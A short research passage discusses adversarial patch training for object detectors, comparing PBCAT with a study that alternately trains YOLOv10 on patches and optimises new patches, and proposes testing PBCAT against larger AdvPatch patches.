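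No replication of PBCAT or new attack on it seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest work on patch-trained detectors is *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, which alternates between training YOLOv10 on patches and optimising new patches against the result. Each round of training made the detector stronger, but it still scored lower with new patches than with plain grey ones, so some of the harm came from the patches' pattern rather than from what they covered. PBCAT's code is public, and running AdvPatch against the trained detector with edges of 0.3 and 0.4 of the diagonal would give the first measurement of how it performs against patches larger than its training square.
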